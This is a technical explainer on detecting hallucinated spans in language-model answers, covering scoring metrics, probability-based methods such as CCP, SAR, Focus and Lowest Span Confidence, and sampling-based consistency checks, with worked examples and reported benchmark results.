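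**Character IoU** measures how closely a detector's marks overlap with the reference marks. Missing or extra characters lower the score, so a detector needs both the right words and the right boundaries to score well. For the same marks, IoU is lower than F1 unless the marks are perfect or entirely wrong. For example, an IoU of 0.50 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67. Vázquez and colleagues calculate IoU for each answer and average the results, so a wrong year in a short answer counts as much as several errors in a long one.

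**Mu-SHROOM's rank correlation** uses the disagreement between annotators. For each character, Vázquez and colleagues calculate the share of annotators who marked it. They then compute the Spearman correlation between these shares and the detector's probabilities, which compares how the two rank the characters and ignores the size of the numbers. If all the annotators marked "Bristol" and a third of them also marked "in", the ideal detector would give the characters in "Bristol" the highest probability, those in "in" a lower one, and all others the lowest.

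A detector can lose points on this measure for small score differences between words that no annotator marked. Suppose every annotator marked only "Bristol", and spaces get a score of 0. The maximum scores rank "Bristol" highest, but their correlation is only 0.67 because they also give different scores to "was", "born" and "1815". If the software instead applies a threshold of 0.45 and submits a 1 for each marked character and a 0 for the rest, the correlation rises to 0.75, even though "1815" is now wrongly marked.

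The winner of the Spanish competition, a team called ATLANTIS, had an IoU of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.01. Its correlations in Spanish, English and German all match those of the mark-all baseline to four decimal places, so these entries likely gave every character the same probability and contained no ranking. Vázquez and colleagues interpret this kind of gap between IoU and correlation differently, as good decisions about what to mark combined with poor ranking.

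For the Lovelace sentence, with all annotators marking only "Bristol", the results are:

| Measure | Mean | Maximum | Mark everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, words | 0.86 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AP, words | 0.50 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Best-threshold F1, words | 0.67 | 1 | 0.22 |
| IoU, threshold 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| IoU, threshold 0.55 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| IoU, threshold 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |

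### Answers without errors

AUROC and AP need at least one hallucinated word, so they are undefined for a single correct answer. Researchers can instead pool the words of many answers, and a correct answer then adds words that should score low.

IoU has a similar problem when neither the annotators nor the detector marked anything, because the formula gives 0/0. Vázquez and colleagues set the IoU to 1 in that case, and to 0 if the detector marked even one character. For the rank correlation, a detector gets 1 on an answer that no annotator marked if it gives every token the same probability, and 0 if the probabilities differ at all, however low they are.

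The rule has little effect on Mu-SHROOM because the organisers looked for faulty answers. A detector that marks nothing earns points only on error-free answers, so its IoU equals the share of answers that are error-free. It gets 0.03 in English and 0.09 in Spanish, which works out to 5 of 154 answers and 13 of 152. The rule would matter more in PsiloQA, where about 14,000 answers contain no hallucination.

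### What marking everything earns

The mark-all baseline needs no detector. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie and counts half, and its AP is simply the share of hallucinated items. On a single answer its IoU is the share of characters that the annotators marked. That share varies widely between the languages of Mu-SHROOM:

| Language | Mark-all IoU | Best team's IoU |
|---|---|---|
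| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| English | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Swedish | 0.54 | 0.64 |

An IoU of 0.50 is close to the best result in Spanish, but in Swedish it is worse than the baseline of marking everything. That baseline beat 12 of the 41 teams in English and 15 of the 27 in Swedish.

Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 can also make a detector equivalent to the baseline of marking everything. On HalluEntity, where 15% of entities are hallucinated, that baseline has a precision of 0.15, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.26. Yeh and colleagues report the same figures as the best result with Llama3-8B for claim-conditioned probability, a score designed to ignore uncertainty about wording. The score's AP was 0.25, so its ranking contained some information, but no threshold gave a better F1 than marking every entity.

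The same thing may have happened in PsiloQA. Rykov and colleagues tested three uncertainty scores whose AP in English ranged from 59.4 to 63.6, yet all three had an IoU of 45.69. They also tied on IoU in Czech, Finnish and Hindi. Scores that rank characters differently should not produce identical overlaps in four languages unless the thresholds were so low that all three marked nearly everything. Rykov and colleagues do not comment on the ties or report a mark-all baseline. If this explanation is right, marking every English answer in full would give an IoU of roughly 45.69.

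## What can the probabilities of a single answer reveal?

Negative log-likelihood and entropy are the two basic scores that use only the token probabilities of a single answer. Claim-Conditioned Probability, Shifting Attention to Relevance and Focus each correct a fault in these scores, and Lowest Span Confidence finds the stretch of an answer with the lowest confidence.

### Negative log-likelihood and entropy

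Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the scoring model found the written token:

negative log-likelihood = −log P(token | everything before it)

With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 scores 0. A probability of 0.90 gives 0.11, 0.30 gives 1.20 and 0.01 gives 4.61.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary at that position:

entropy = −sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log P(v)

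The entropy at a token position is the average negative log-likelihood of tokens sampled from the model at that position. It is 0 if one token has all the probability, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. It depends only on the preceding text, so it stays the same whichever token comes next.

The two scores can therefore disagree. Suppose that after "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815 in" a model gives "London" a probability of 0.95 and five other towns, including Bristol, 0.01 each. If the next word in the answer is "Bristol", negative log-likelihood is 4.61, a clear warning, but entropy is only 0.28. Now suppose the model gives "London" 0.50 and fifty other towns 0.01 each. If the next word is "London", negative log-likelihood is a moderate 0.69, but entropy is 2.65, a strong warning about a correct word.

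Entropy is a poor guide when the text contains a word that the scoring model would hardly ever choose. This can happen when the software samples words at random, or when one model scores another's text. The two scores differ less when a model scores its own greedily decoded text.

Negative log-likelihood and entropy take almost no extra compute if the software saves the probabilities while the model generates the answer. Otherwise, the scoring model has to process the finished answer once. Negative log-likelihood requires only the probability of each generated token, while exact entropy requires the full distribution at each position.

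### Claim-Conditioned Probability

Negative log-likelihood and entropy treat every alternative as a sign of doubt, even a synonym or a word that would start a different statement. Fadeeva and colleagues designed Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) to count only the alternatives that conflict with what the answer says:

CCP = P(words with the same meaning) / P(words with the same or a conflicting meaning)

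The calculation for one word has four steps:

1. The software takes the ten most probable words at that position, including the written one.
2. It puts each alternative in place of the written word and cuts off the text after it.
3. An NLI model judges whether each new version entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the original.
4. Words that entail the original go into both sums, words that contradict it go only into the lower one, and neutral words go into neither.

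A neutral verdict suggests that the alternative word would have begun another type of claim, such as a date instead of a place. Dropping such words is valid if each meaning belongs to only one type of claim, as Fadeeva and colleagues assume.

With invented probabilities, the calculation separates two words that negative log-likelihood cannot tell apart:

| Text so far | Written word | Alternatives | Negative log-likelihood | CCP | −log CCP |
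|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815 in" | "Bristol", 0.30 | "London", 0.45, contradicts; "the", 0.15, neutral | 1.20 | 0.30/0.75 = 0.40 | 0.92 |
| "Ada Lovelace was a" | "writer", 0.30 | "author", 0.50, entails | 1.20 | 0.80/0.80 = 1 | 0 |

The wrong city still has most of its original score, and the score for the correct word "writer" falls to zero. But the method doesn't show which city is right. If the answer had correctly said "London", CCP would be 0.45/0.75, or 0.60, and the city would still score 0.51.

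For the same set of probabilities, −log CCP cannot exceed negative log-likelihood, because the numerator always includes the written word's probability and the denominator is at most 1. The correction therefore removes false alarms but can't raise the score of a confident error. It can still help catch errors indirectly. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that with fewer false alarms, a user can set a lower threshold, which exposes some false claims that other scores miss. In their example from a biography of Madonna, CCP flags a wrong number of awards, while the probability baseline flags a correct statement.

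In the original version of CCP, Fadeeva and colleagues compare whole words, which they build from tokens by beam search, a method that follows several likely continuations at once. They also fix CCP at 1 for function words such as "in" and "was", so these words never add uncertainty.

### How CCP performed on claims

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on claims rather than single words. They scored each claim as 1 minus the product of its words' CCP values. Four models each wrote English biographies of 100 famous people, GPT-4 split the texts into claims, and FActScore labelled the claims using Wikipedia.

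The table gives AUROC for separating unsupported claims from supported ones. Fadeeva and colleagues' maximum probability baseline ranks claims in exactly the same order as summed negative log-likelihood. For entropy, they took the highest value in each claim because it worked better than the average in preliminary experiments.

| Model | Unsupported claims | CCP | Summed negative log-likelihood | Highest entropy |
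|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13B | 21.8% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Jais 13B | 15.7% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.6% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

CCP ranked first for all four models, but an AUROC of 0.66 means it rates a supported claim as more doubtful than an unsupported one about a third of the time. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that CCP did worse on GPT-3.5-turbo because OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives, but that is probably not the main reason. Cutting the number from ten to five for another model lowered AUROC by only 0.02, and the summed probabilities, which use no alternatives, also did badly on GPT-3.5-turbo.

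All the scores became less accurate as Fadeeva and colleagues included more of each biography. They think the models begin with well-known facts and then move on to harder ones.

Two people also checked 100 of Vicuna's claims by hand. Against their labels, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, the highest entropy had 0.69 and FActScore had 0.72. CCP scored higher than FActScore even though only FActScore has access to Wikipedia, but the gap of 0.06 could easily be chance because only about 30 of the 100 claims were false.

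CCP added little computation. Writing and scoring the biographies took 18.5 seconds with plain probabilities and 20.1 seconds with CCP. Using an NLI model with 22 million parameters instead of 350 million reduced the CCP time to 19.1 seconds with no loss of accuracy. These times exclude splitting the text into claims and matching them to the answer.

Fadeeva and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, using Vicuna's biographies. The text shown to the NLI model made the most difference:

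| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original: NLI model sees the earlier words of the same claim | 0.66 |
| NLI model sees only the two words being compared | 0.64 |
| NLI model sees everything earlier in the sentence | 0.59 |
| Function words treated like any other word | 0.63 |
| Lowest CCP in the claim instead of the product | 0.64 |

Given the whole sentence, the NLI model weighted the shared text too heavily and returned "entails" too often. If it made that mistake for "London" in the Lovelace example, CCP for "Bristol" would be 0.75/0.75, and the wrong city would score 0, like the harmless "writer". At 0.59, this version was no better than the plain probabilities.

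### Shifting Attention to Relevance

Adding up or averaging negative log-likelihood has another fault, which is that a surprising preposition counts as much as a surprising city. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) proposes a correction, called SAR for short, that gives more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. In the version that Yeh and colleagues apply to single tokens, the score is

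SAR = negative log-likelihood × (1 − similarity)

An embedding model turns the complete sentence and the sentence without the token into two lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The cosine similarity measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and it is 1 if removing the token changes nothing.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the similarity is 0.85 without "Bristol" and 0.99 without "was". If both tokens have a probability of 0.30, "Bristol" scores 1.20 × 0.15, or 0.18, while "was" scores 1.20 × 0.01, or 0.012. An important word can score just as high when it is correct. If "writer" has the same probability and removing it also lowers the similarity to 0.85, it scores 0.18 too. CCP handles "writer" better when, as here, most of the remaining probability went to a synonym.

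Another weakness of the weight is that it depends on the rest of the sentence. Deleting half of a two-part name may barely change the embedding because the other half remains, so an informative token can get a low weight.

SAR needs only the probabilities of the written tokens and a separate embedding model that anyone can run. Longer texts take more computation because the embedding model has to process one shortened version of the text for every token.

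*Shifting Attention to Relevance* uses the token weights to judge complete answers. It also has a sentence-level part, which compares several sampled answers and lowers the uncertainty of those that agree in meaning with the others. The paper tests the token-level and sentence-level parts, separately and combined, on questions from datasets such as SciQ and TriviaQA, using AUROC to measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The tests don't check whether the scores identify the wrong words within an answer.

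### Focus

Tianhang Zhang and colleagues proposed Focus in 2023. It combines three corrections and needs the most access to the model of any score in this family, because it uses both the full distribution and the attention weights. Yeh and colleagues describe it as follows.

The language-analysis program spaCy selects the keywords, mainly by part of speech and by whether a word belongs to a name, date or similar expression. Every other token scores 0.

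**Word rarity.** A rare name can have a low probability simply because it is rare. Focus multiplies each token's probability by its inverse document frequency (IDF), which is higher for tokens that occur in fewer documents, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Yeh and colleagues calculated these frequencies from a million documents. The basic score of a keyword is then

h = −log(adjusted probability) + 2^(adjusted entropy in bits)

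The last term can be read as the number of equally likely candidates that would produce the same entropy.

**Earlier doubt.** A model that has just written "Bristol" may go on to describe a Bristol childhood with high confidence, because each new detail fits the mistake. Focus therefore passes uncertainty forward:

Focus score = h + 0.9 × (average score of earlier tokens, weighted by attention)

For each pair of tokens, the software takes the largest attention weight across all layers and heads. It then rescales the weights on all earlier tokens so they add up to 1.

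Suppose that, of the three candidates in the CCP example, "London" has an IDF of 2, "Bristol" has an IDF of 3, and "the" has an IDF of 0 because it occurs in every document. If we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, multiplying each candidate's probability by its IDF gives 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 for "London", 0.30 × 3 = 0.9 for "Bristol" and 0 for "the". After normalization, each city has an adjusted probability of 0.5, and the entropy is 1 bit. The h of "Bristol" is therefore −ln 0.5 + 2¹ = 0.69 + 2 = 2.69.

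If half of the attention falls on "1815", which scored 1.2, and the other half on words that scored 0, the earlier doubt adds 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The final score for "Bristol" is then 3.23. If "1815" had been more doubtful, with a score of 4, "Bristol" would have scored 4.49 even with its own probabilities unchanged.

The formula gives even a completely certain keyword an h of 1, because 2^0 = 1, so every keyword outranks every function word, however improbable the function word is. Keywords also tend to score higher later in the text. If all keywords were certain and half of each one's attention always went to earlier keywords, their scores would climb from 1 towards about 1.8 with no increase in uncertainty. This may help where errors cluster near the end of a sentence, but it also raises the scores of correct words there.

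Focus needs only one pass of the text through the scoring model, with no second language model or extra answers. But the scoring model must have open weights, and the software has to save attention from every layer.

### Changes made for single words

By the account of Yeh and colleagues, researchers had typically evaluated CCP, SAR and Focus on sentences, which left open whether they could pick out the wrong part. Applying them to entities meant changing more than the labels. The changes to CCP were the largest:

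| Part of the method | Fadeeva and colleagues | Yeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the probabilities | The model that wrote the text | 17 other models reading ChatGPT's biographies |
| Unit with a CCP value | Whole words | Tokens |
| NLI model | DeBERTa-large | DeBERTa-base |
| Text shown to the NLI model | Earlier words of the same claim | The preceding context |
| Function words | CCP fixed at 1 | No exception in the formula |
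| Combination | Product over a claim | Mean of −log CCP over an entity |

Some of these changes should matter little. In the tests on Vicuna's claims, using the smaller DeBERTa model gave an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.66. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried a length-adjusted product, which ranks texts in the same order as the mean of −log CCP, and it too had an AUROC of 0.65.

The treatment of function words is more likely to hurt performance, because HalluEntity has many neutral words and any uncertainty about how a sentence will continue can cause false alarms on them.

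The context could matter most. If the NLI model was given the whole preceding sentence, it may have had the same tendency to output "entails" that cancelled CCP's advantage in the earlier tests. That would help explain why CCP had the same AUROC as plain negative log-likelihood on HalluEntity, but Yeh and colleagues do not test it.

Yeh and colleagues kept SAR's token weights but left out its comparison of several answers. They averaged the results over each entity instead of combining them over the whole answer. For Focus, they set the share of uncertainty carried over from earlier tokens to 0.9, as in the original paper. Rykov and colleagues calculated token probability, CCP and Focus for each token in PsiloQA's answers.

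### Lowest Span Confidence

CCP, SAR and Focus all need something beyond the probabilities of the written tokens. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, use those probabilities alone. Their starting point is that averaging over a long answer can hide a short error, while the least probable token may be only a rare name or an unusual split. They slide a window of two neighbouring words over the answer and keep the pair with the lowest confidence:

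1. The software rebuilds complete words from the tokens, using the spaces in the text.
2. It averages the token probabilities within each word.
3. It averages the results for each pair of neighbouring words.
4. It takes the lowest pair average and reports its negative logarithm as the answer's score.

Suppose the last three words of the Lovelace sentence, "1815 in Bristol", have confidences of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.30, and all earlier words have at least 0.90. The pair "1815 in" averages 0.65 and "in Bristol" averages 0.50. "In Bristol" is the weakest pair, so the answer scores −log 0.50, or 0.69.

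Averaging the probabilities of neighbouring words reduces false alarms from a single low value, but that low value can also mark a real error. If "Bristol" had a probability of only 0.01 and "in" had 0.95, their average would be 0.48. Two correct words at 0.45 each would have a lower average and so look more suspicious.

The method is fast. For 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B took 11.2 seconds to write one answer each and record the probabilities. Writing the six extra answers that several competing methods need brought the total to 30.7 seconds, not counting the time to compare their meanings.

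Qiao and colleagues mainly tested whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones. They used four models and four question-answering datasets, with about 2,000 answers for each combination. An answer counted as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of a reference answer. They also scored 899 RAGTruth answers that humans had labeled. The table compares rules that all use the same token probabilities.

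| What determines the answer's score | AUROC, question answering | AUROC, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Least probable token | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Least confident word | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Least confident pair of neighbours (Lowest Span Confidence) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Least confident run of five words | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Two least confident words anywhere | 0.82 | 0.44 |
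| Least confident sentence | 0.69 | 0.67 |

On question answering, local scores clearly beat the average over all tokens. Using the two least confident words anywhere in the answer, even if they weren't neighbours, did slightly better still. On RAGTruth, longer windows did better and whole sentences did best, so no single width suited both kinds of answer.

The RAGTruth figure of 0.59 also combines tasks with very different results. Lowest Span Confidence had an AUROC of 0.62 on question answering, but 0.50 on summaries and 0.49 on texts written from structured data, both no better than guessing.

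Qiao and colleagues also compared it with MARS, a relative of SAR that uses a trained model to weight each part of an answer by importance. Over the 16 question-answering combinations, MARS had an average AUROC of 0.64, against 0.80 for the other method. The gap was smaller, 0.77 against 0.82, on the two datasets whose questions come without a passage or earlier conversation. These two datasets give a fairer comparison, because MARS's importance model was never given such extra text.

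Lowest Span Confidence, like the maximum over a long span, raises more false alarms on long answers. When Qiao and colleagues set its threshold to catch 80% of wrong answers, it also flagged 30% of the correct answers in the shortest quarter and 71% in the longest.

These AUROC figures don't measure whether the chosen pair is the error. Qiao and colleagues tested that on a smaller scale, using the 411 RAGTruth answers that contain a hallucination. The chosen pair overlapped a marked span in only 14.3% of them, and at least one of the three weakest spans did so in 35.5%. They don't report how often a random pair would overlap a marked span, so it is hard to say how these rates compare with chance.

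The token IoU was 0.014, which was bound to be low because two words can cover only a small part of RAGTruth's long spans. Average precision over tokens, which doesn't depend on marking the whole span, was 0.17, compared with 0.14 for the least probable token. Qiao and colleagues treat the pair as supporting evidence of an error's location and don't claim that it marks the exact boundaries.

One example shows when the method works. The answer says that "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", whereas the source says that India opposed American involvement. The least probable word pair, "opposed Indian", puts the answer's score at the 99.9th percentile. Averaging over all tokens puts it at only the 39.5th percentile, because the rest of the text is fluent and probable.

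The other answer explains how to bake hard-boiled eggs, but its sources contain no such instructions. The model wrote the instructions with high confidence, and both Lowest Span Confidence and the token average put the answer near the first percentile.

Qiao and colleagues then examined all the hallucinated RAGTruth answers that were at least as probable, on average, as a typical correct answer. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, Lowest Span Confidence caught 9.4% of these hallucinated answers, about what random flagging would achieve. The other four probability rules in that test caught between 0% and 5.9%.

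## How can repeated sampling give each word a score?

A researcher can also look for errors by asking the model the same question several more times and comparing the new answers with the original. A fact the model has learned should recur in most of the answers, while an invented detail should change from one to the next. Manakul, Liusie and Gales based a 2023 hallucination test, SelfCheckGPT, on this idea.

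Suppose the original answer is "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815 in Bristol". Of ten new answers, seven name London as the birthplace, two name Bristol and one names Kent. The simplest score for a word is the share of new answers that disagree with it:

score = 1 − (new answers that agree / all new answers)

"Bristol" scores 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. If the original answer had said "London", that word would have scored 0.3. If all ten new answers also give 1815, the year scores 0.

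Ten answers give only a rough estimate of how often the model produces a word. If "Bristol" appears in two of the ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. If it appears in four of 20, the interval is still 6% to 44%.

The calculation also assumes that someone has found the part of each new answer that corresponds to "Bristol". One answer might read "Lord Byron's daughter was born in the capital in December 1815", which puts the place before the date and contains no city name, so words can't be matched by their position alone. Yeh and colleagues left sampling methods out of their tests on HalluEntity because those methods lacked word-level scores. They see this as both a weakness of the methods and a limitation of their dataset.

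### Counting words

The word-frequency version of SelfCheckGPT avoids matching altogether. The software pools the words of the new answers, of which there were 20 in the original experiments, and adds the original answer so that no word has a count of zero. Each word then scores

score = −log (occurrences of the word / all words in the pool)

Suppose the ten new answers about Lovelace repeat the original sentence and change only the place. The pool then has 11 sentences of eight words each, or 88 words.

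| Word in the original answer | Occurrences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 22 | 1.39 |
| "1815" | 11 | 2.08 |
| "London", if the answer had said so | 8 | 2.40 |
| "Bristol" | 3 | 3.38 |

"Bristol" correctly gets the highest score. But a correct detail that none of the new answers mentions, such as the name of Lovelace's mother, would occur once and score even higher, at 4.48. The method also counts words without regard to meaning, so a new answer stating that Lovelace never lived in Bristol would lower the score of "Bristol".

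Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on passages GPT-3 had written about people. They measured how well it found false sentences and ranked whole passages, but not how well the counts pick out single words.

### Comparing short stretches of text

Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, built a sampling system for the Mu-SHROOM competition that compares short stretches of text:

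1. Llama-3.2-3B writes 20 new answers to the question, each with at most 64 tokens.
2. The software cuts the original answer into overlapping windows. For English, each window has a length of five, and a new one starts every three positions.
3. For every window, it searches the new answers for stretches with similar wording.
4. It scores the window from the matches it finds.
5. It adjusts the edges to fit words, phrases and names, merges overlapping windows, and marks those above a threshold, which is 0.5 for English.

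The score in step 4 has three parts:

score = 0.4 × semantic entropy + 0.4 × lexical entropy + 0.2 × share of new answers without a match

Lexical entropy is high when the matches have many different wordings. Semantic entropy here depends on how similar each match is in meaning to the window. (It differs from the better-known method of the same name.)

Applied exactly as printed, these formulas can mark text that the new answers repeat and leave unmatched text unmarked, which is the opposite of their purpose. Suppose all 20 new answers repeat a window word for word, and each match counts separately. The similarity is then spread evenly over 20 matches, so the semantic entropy is log 20, or 3.0. The window scores 1.2, and the software marks it. A window that no new answer matches has no entropy and scores only 0.2, so it stays unmarked. The software may rescale the entropies or treat unmatched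 windows separately, but Vemula and Krishnamurthy mention neither.

The sampling has two more problems. Llama-3.2-3B wrote only a few of the answers it helps to check, all in Farsi, so its samples don't show how sure the original model was about the rest. Vemula and Krishnamurthy also set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0.1. If a model gives "London" a probability of 0.45 and "Bristol" 0.30, sampling at temperature 1 produces "London" 1.5 times as often as "Bristol". At 0.1, the ratio rises to about 58, which hides most of the model's doubt.

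In the results table, the system has an English IoU of 0.366, compared with 0.349 for marking everything, and a rank correlation of 0.21. The running text gives the English IoU as 0.347, which would put the system just below the baseline. In the table, it beats the baseline in 11 of the 14 languages. The largest gain is in Italian (0.40 against 0.28), and the largest loss is in Swedish (0.40 against 0.54).

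Vemula and Krishnamurthy found that noise in the new answers makes the system flag correct text. In a Swedish answer about a castle ruin in Pennard, the system found most of the false passage about the castle's name, but it also marked the Swedish words for "near the beach" and the word "Bay", which the annotators had left unmarked. Such false alarms could happen if the sampled model does not know a true detail or leaves it out.

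### Aligning single tokens

Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, address the matching problem more directly by using the program SimAlign to pair each token of the original answer with a similar token in every new answer. SimAlign compares tokens using embeddings from the multilingual model XLM-R. These embeddings reflect context, so SimAlign can match tokens even if the word order changes. A token's consistency score is its median similarity over all the new answers, and a low score indicates a hallucination.

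Suppose "Bristol" has a similarity of 1 to another "Bristol", 0.7 to "London" and 0.6 to "Kent". If ten sampled answers give seven Londons, two Bristols and one Kent, the median similarity is 0.7. If six of the ten had said "Bristol", the median would be 1, the same as if all ten had agreed. The median thus keeps a few odd answers from distorting the score, but it also ignores disagreement from a minority. The name of another English city may also have a fairly similar embedding, which leaves only a small gap between the scores for a match and a contradiction.

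The threshold therefore matters a lot. Wastl and colleagues chose one for each answering model using about half of the labelled validation answers, then gave each word the label that most of its tokens had received.

One test used at least 30 new answers from the same model that wrote the original, five at each of six or more sampling settings. The average IoU over ten languages was 0.409, compared with 0.375 for marking the whole answer as hallucinated. In English, the scores were 0.363 and 0.349.

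Taking the new answers from GPT-4o-mini instead raised the average to 0.469. But asking GPT-4o-mini to list the false spans, without sampling or alignment, did better on average, at 0.504. In French and Finnish, though, comparing the original with GPT-4o-mini's answers worked better than asking for the errors. Wastl and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini may be able to give the right answer in these languages but not locate the wrong words.

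They also tried using only five new answers from the original model, all produced with the same sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.3, the average IoU on the validation answers was 0.406 or 0.401, depending on another sampling setting. This was about the same as the 0.404 reached with all the new answers, of which there were 30 or more. At a temperature of 0.1, where the five answers varied little and were nearly identical, the average was lower, at 0.355 or 0.378.

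### Sampling from the middle of an answer

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely sampled answers spread over groups with the same meaning. For their long-form tests, Obeso and colleagues adapted it from whole answers to single entities:

1. The software cuts the answer off just before the entity, leaving "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815 in".
2. The model that wrote the answer continues this text ten times, each time with up to twice as many tokens as the original entity.
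3. GPT-4.1 compares the continuations in pairs and links two of them if each entails the other. Continuations connected by links form a cluster.
4. The entity's score is the entropy over the clusters:

semantic entropy = −sum over clusters of share × log share

Cutting the text at the entity largely solves the matching problem, since every continuation begins at the same point. If seven continuations begin with London, two with Bristol and one with Kent, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.80. Ten different places would give an entropy of 2.30, the maximum.

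However, semantic entropy does not depend on which city the original answer named. "London" and "Bristol" would both get 0.80, whereas the share of sampled answers that disagree is 0.3 for "London" and 0.8 for "Bristol". Semantic entropy can show where the model is unsure, but not whether it wrote the right word there.

It can also be high when several different continuations are correct. After "Lovelace was a friend of", for example, the continuations might correctly name Charles Babbage, Mary Somerville and Charles Dickens. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) raises the same objection to consistency checks in general, which it describes as unsuitable for questions with several valid answers.

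On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B to LongFact prompts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as two scores computed without generating new text. The table gives AUROC for all of Obeso and colleagues' long-form tests on two Llama models. HealthBench consists of medical prompts. Obeso and colleagues use token perplexity, which ranks entities in the same order as the highest negative log-likelihood.

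| Prompts | Model | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| LongFact++ | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| LongFact++ | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

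Sampling gave no real advantage in any of these tests, and probes trained on hidden states did far better than all three scores. With the 70B model and a 10% false-alarm rate, semantic entropy detected more hallucinated entities than token entropy on LongFact but fewer on LongFact++ (29% against 37%).

The method did better on mathematics problems, where Obeso and colleagues sampled ten complete solutions and compared only the final answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.78 for token entropy. Final answers are easy to compare, and a problem usually has only one correct answer. But the score applies to the whole solution, so it doesn't show which step is wrong.

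### Substituting words without sampling

A team at the Politecnico di Torino obtains a similar score without sampling any answers. Savelli, Koudounas and Giobergia (2025), in *MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, substitute likely words into the original answer and check whether they contradict it. Their system is a variant of Claim-Conditioned Probability and covers only English:

1. QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger model than those that wrote the answers, reads the text before a word and gives a probability for each possible next token.
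2. The software collects the most probable tokens until they account for 90% of the probability or it reaches one below 0.5%.
3. It puts each of them in the word's place, and an NLI model estimates the probability that the new version contradicts the original.
4. The word's score is the average of these estimates, weighted by how probable each substitute was:

score = sum of (token probability × contradiction probability) / sum of token probabilities

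Suppose the larger model gives "London" a probability of 0.7, "Bristol" 0.2 and "Kent" 0.1. The first two together reach 90%, so the software ignores "Kent". If the NLI model gives a contradiction probability of 0.95 for "London" and 0 for "Bristol" itself, the score is (0.7 × 0.95)/0.9, or 0.74. This is close to the 0.8 from ten new answers because the next-token probabilities show how often the model would choose each city at that point.

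The system's scores have a correlation of 0.300 with the annotators' marks, and its IoU is 0.310, below the 0.349 for marking everything. Multiplying the scores by 1.48, a factor Savelli and colleagues chose using the validation answers, raises the correlation to 0.324 and the IoU to 0.311. A constant factor alone can't change a correlation, so the higher correlation probably comes from capping the results at 1, which turns the highest scores into ties.

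Savelli and colleagues found that their system often misses the later words of an error. One answer wrongly places the town of Speichersdorf in the Black Forest, and the system marks "Black" but not "Forest". Once the text contains "Black", the larger model gives "Forest" a high probability. In another answer, the system marks a wrong boiling point of "212°F" but not the "(100°C)" after it, which is equally wrong because it is the same temperature in Celsius.

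Complete new answers can avoid this problem because the model writes them without the original mistake in its context. If most of them place Speichersdorf in another region, they contradict "Forest" as well as "Black". Obeso and colleagues' version of semantic entropy avoids the problem only within an entity, because its continuations still follow everything earlier in the answer, including any errors.

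### What the extra text costs

Scores based on a single answer can reuse probabilities that the model computed while writing. Sampling multiplies the amount of text to generate:

| Method | New text for each answer | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 20 answers | Counting words |
| Matching windows | 20 answers, at most 1,280 tokens in total | Text search and embeddings |
| Aligning tokens | At least 30 answers | One alignment per new answer |
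| Semantic entropy for entities | 10 short continuations per entity | GPT-4.1 compares up to 45 pairs per entity, in both directions |
| Substituting words | None | One reading by a 32B model, and an NLI comparison for each substitute |

Sampling 20 new answers as long as the original means generating roughly 20 times as many tokens. Running them in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total work.

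Scoring each entity separately requires a lot of computation, especially for long answers. For an answer with 50 entities of five tokens each, the model would write 500 continuations with up to 5,000 tokens in total, and GPT-4.1 would make up to 4,500 entailment judgments. On LongFact, this method achieves about the same AUROC as the token probabilities.

*Decoding Memories* (2025) observes that repeated answers often share their opening words and other stretches of text, and proposes a way to reuse the computation for the shared text. In tests on four datasets, including TriviaQA, this made generation up to three times as fast without harming detection.

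### When every answer repeats the mistake

If all ten new answers also say Lovelace was born in Bristol, the wrong city scores as well as a well-known fact on all these measures. The share of answers that disagree and the semantic entropy are both 0. In the word-frequency version, "Bristol" occurs 11 times and scores 2.08, the same as the correct year. Token alignment finds a perfect match in every answer.

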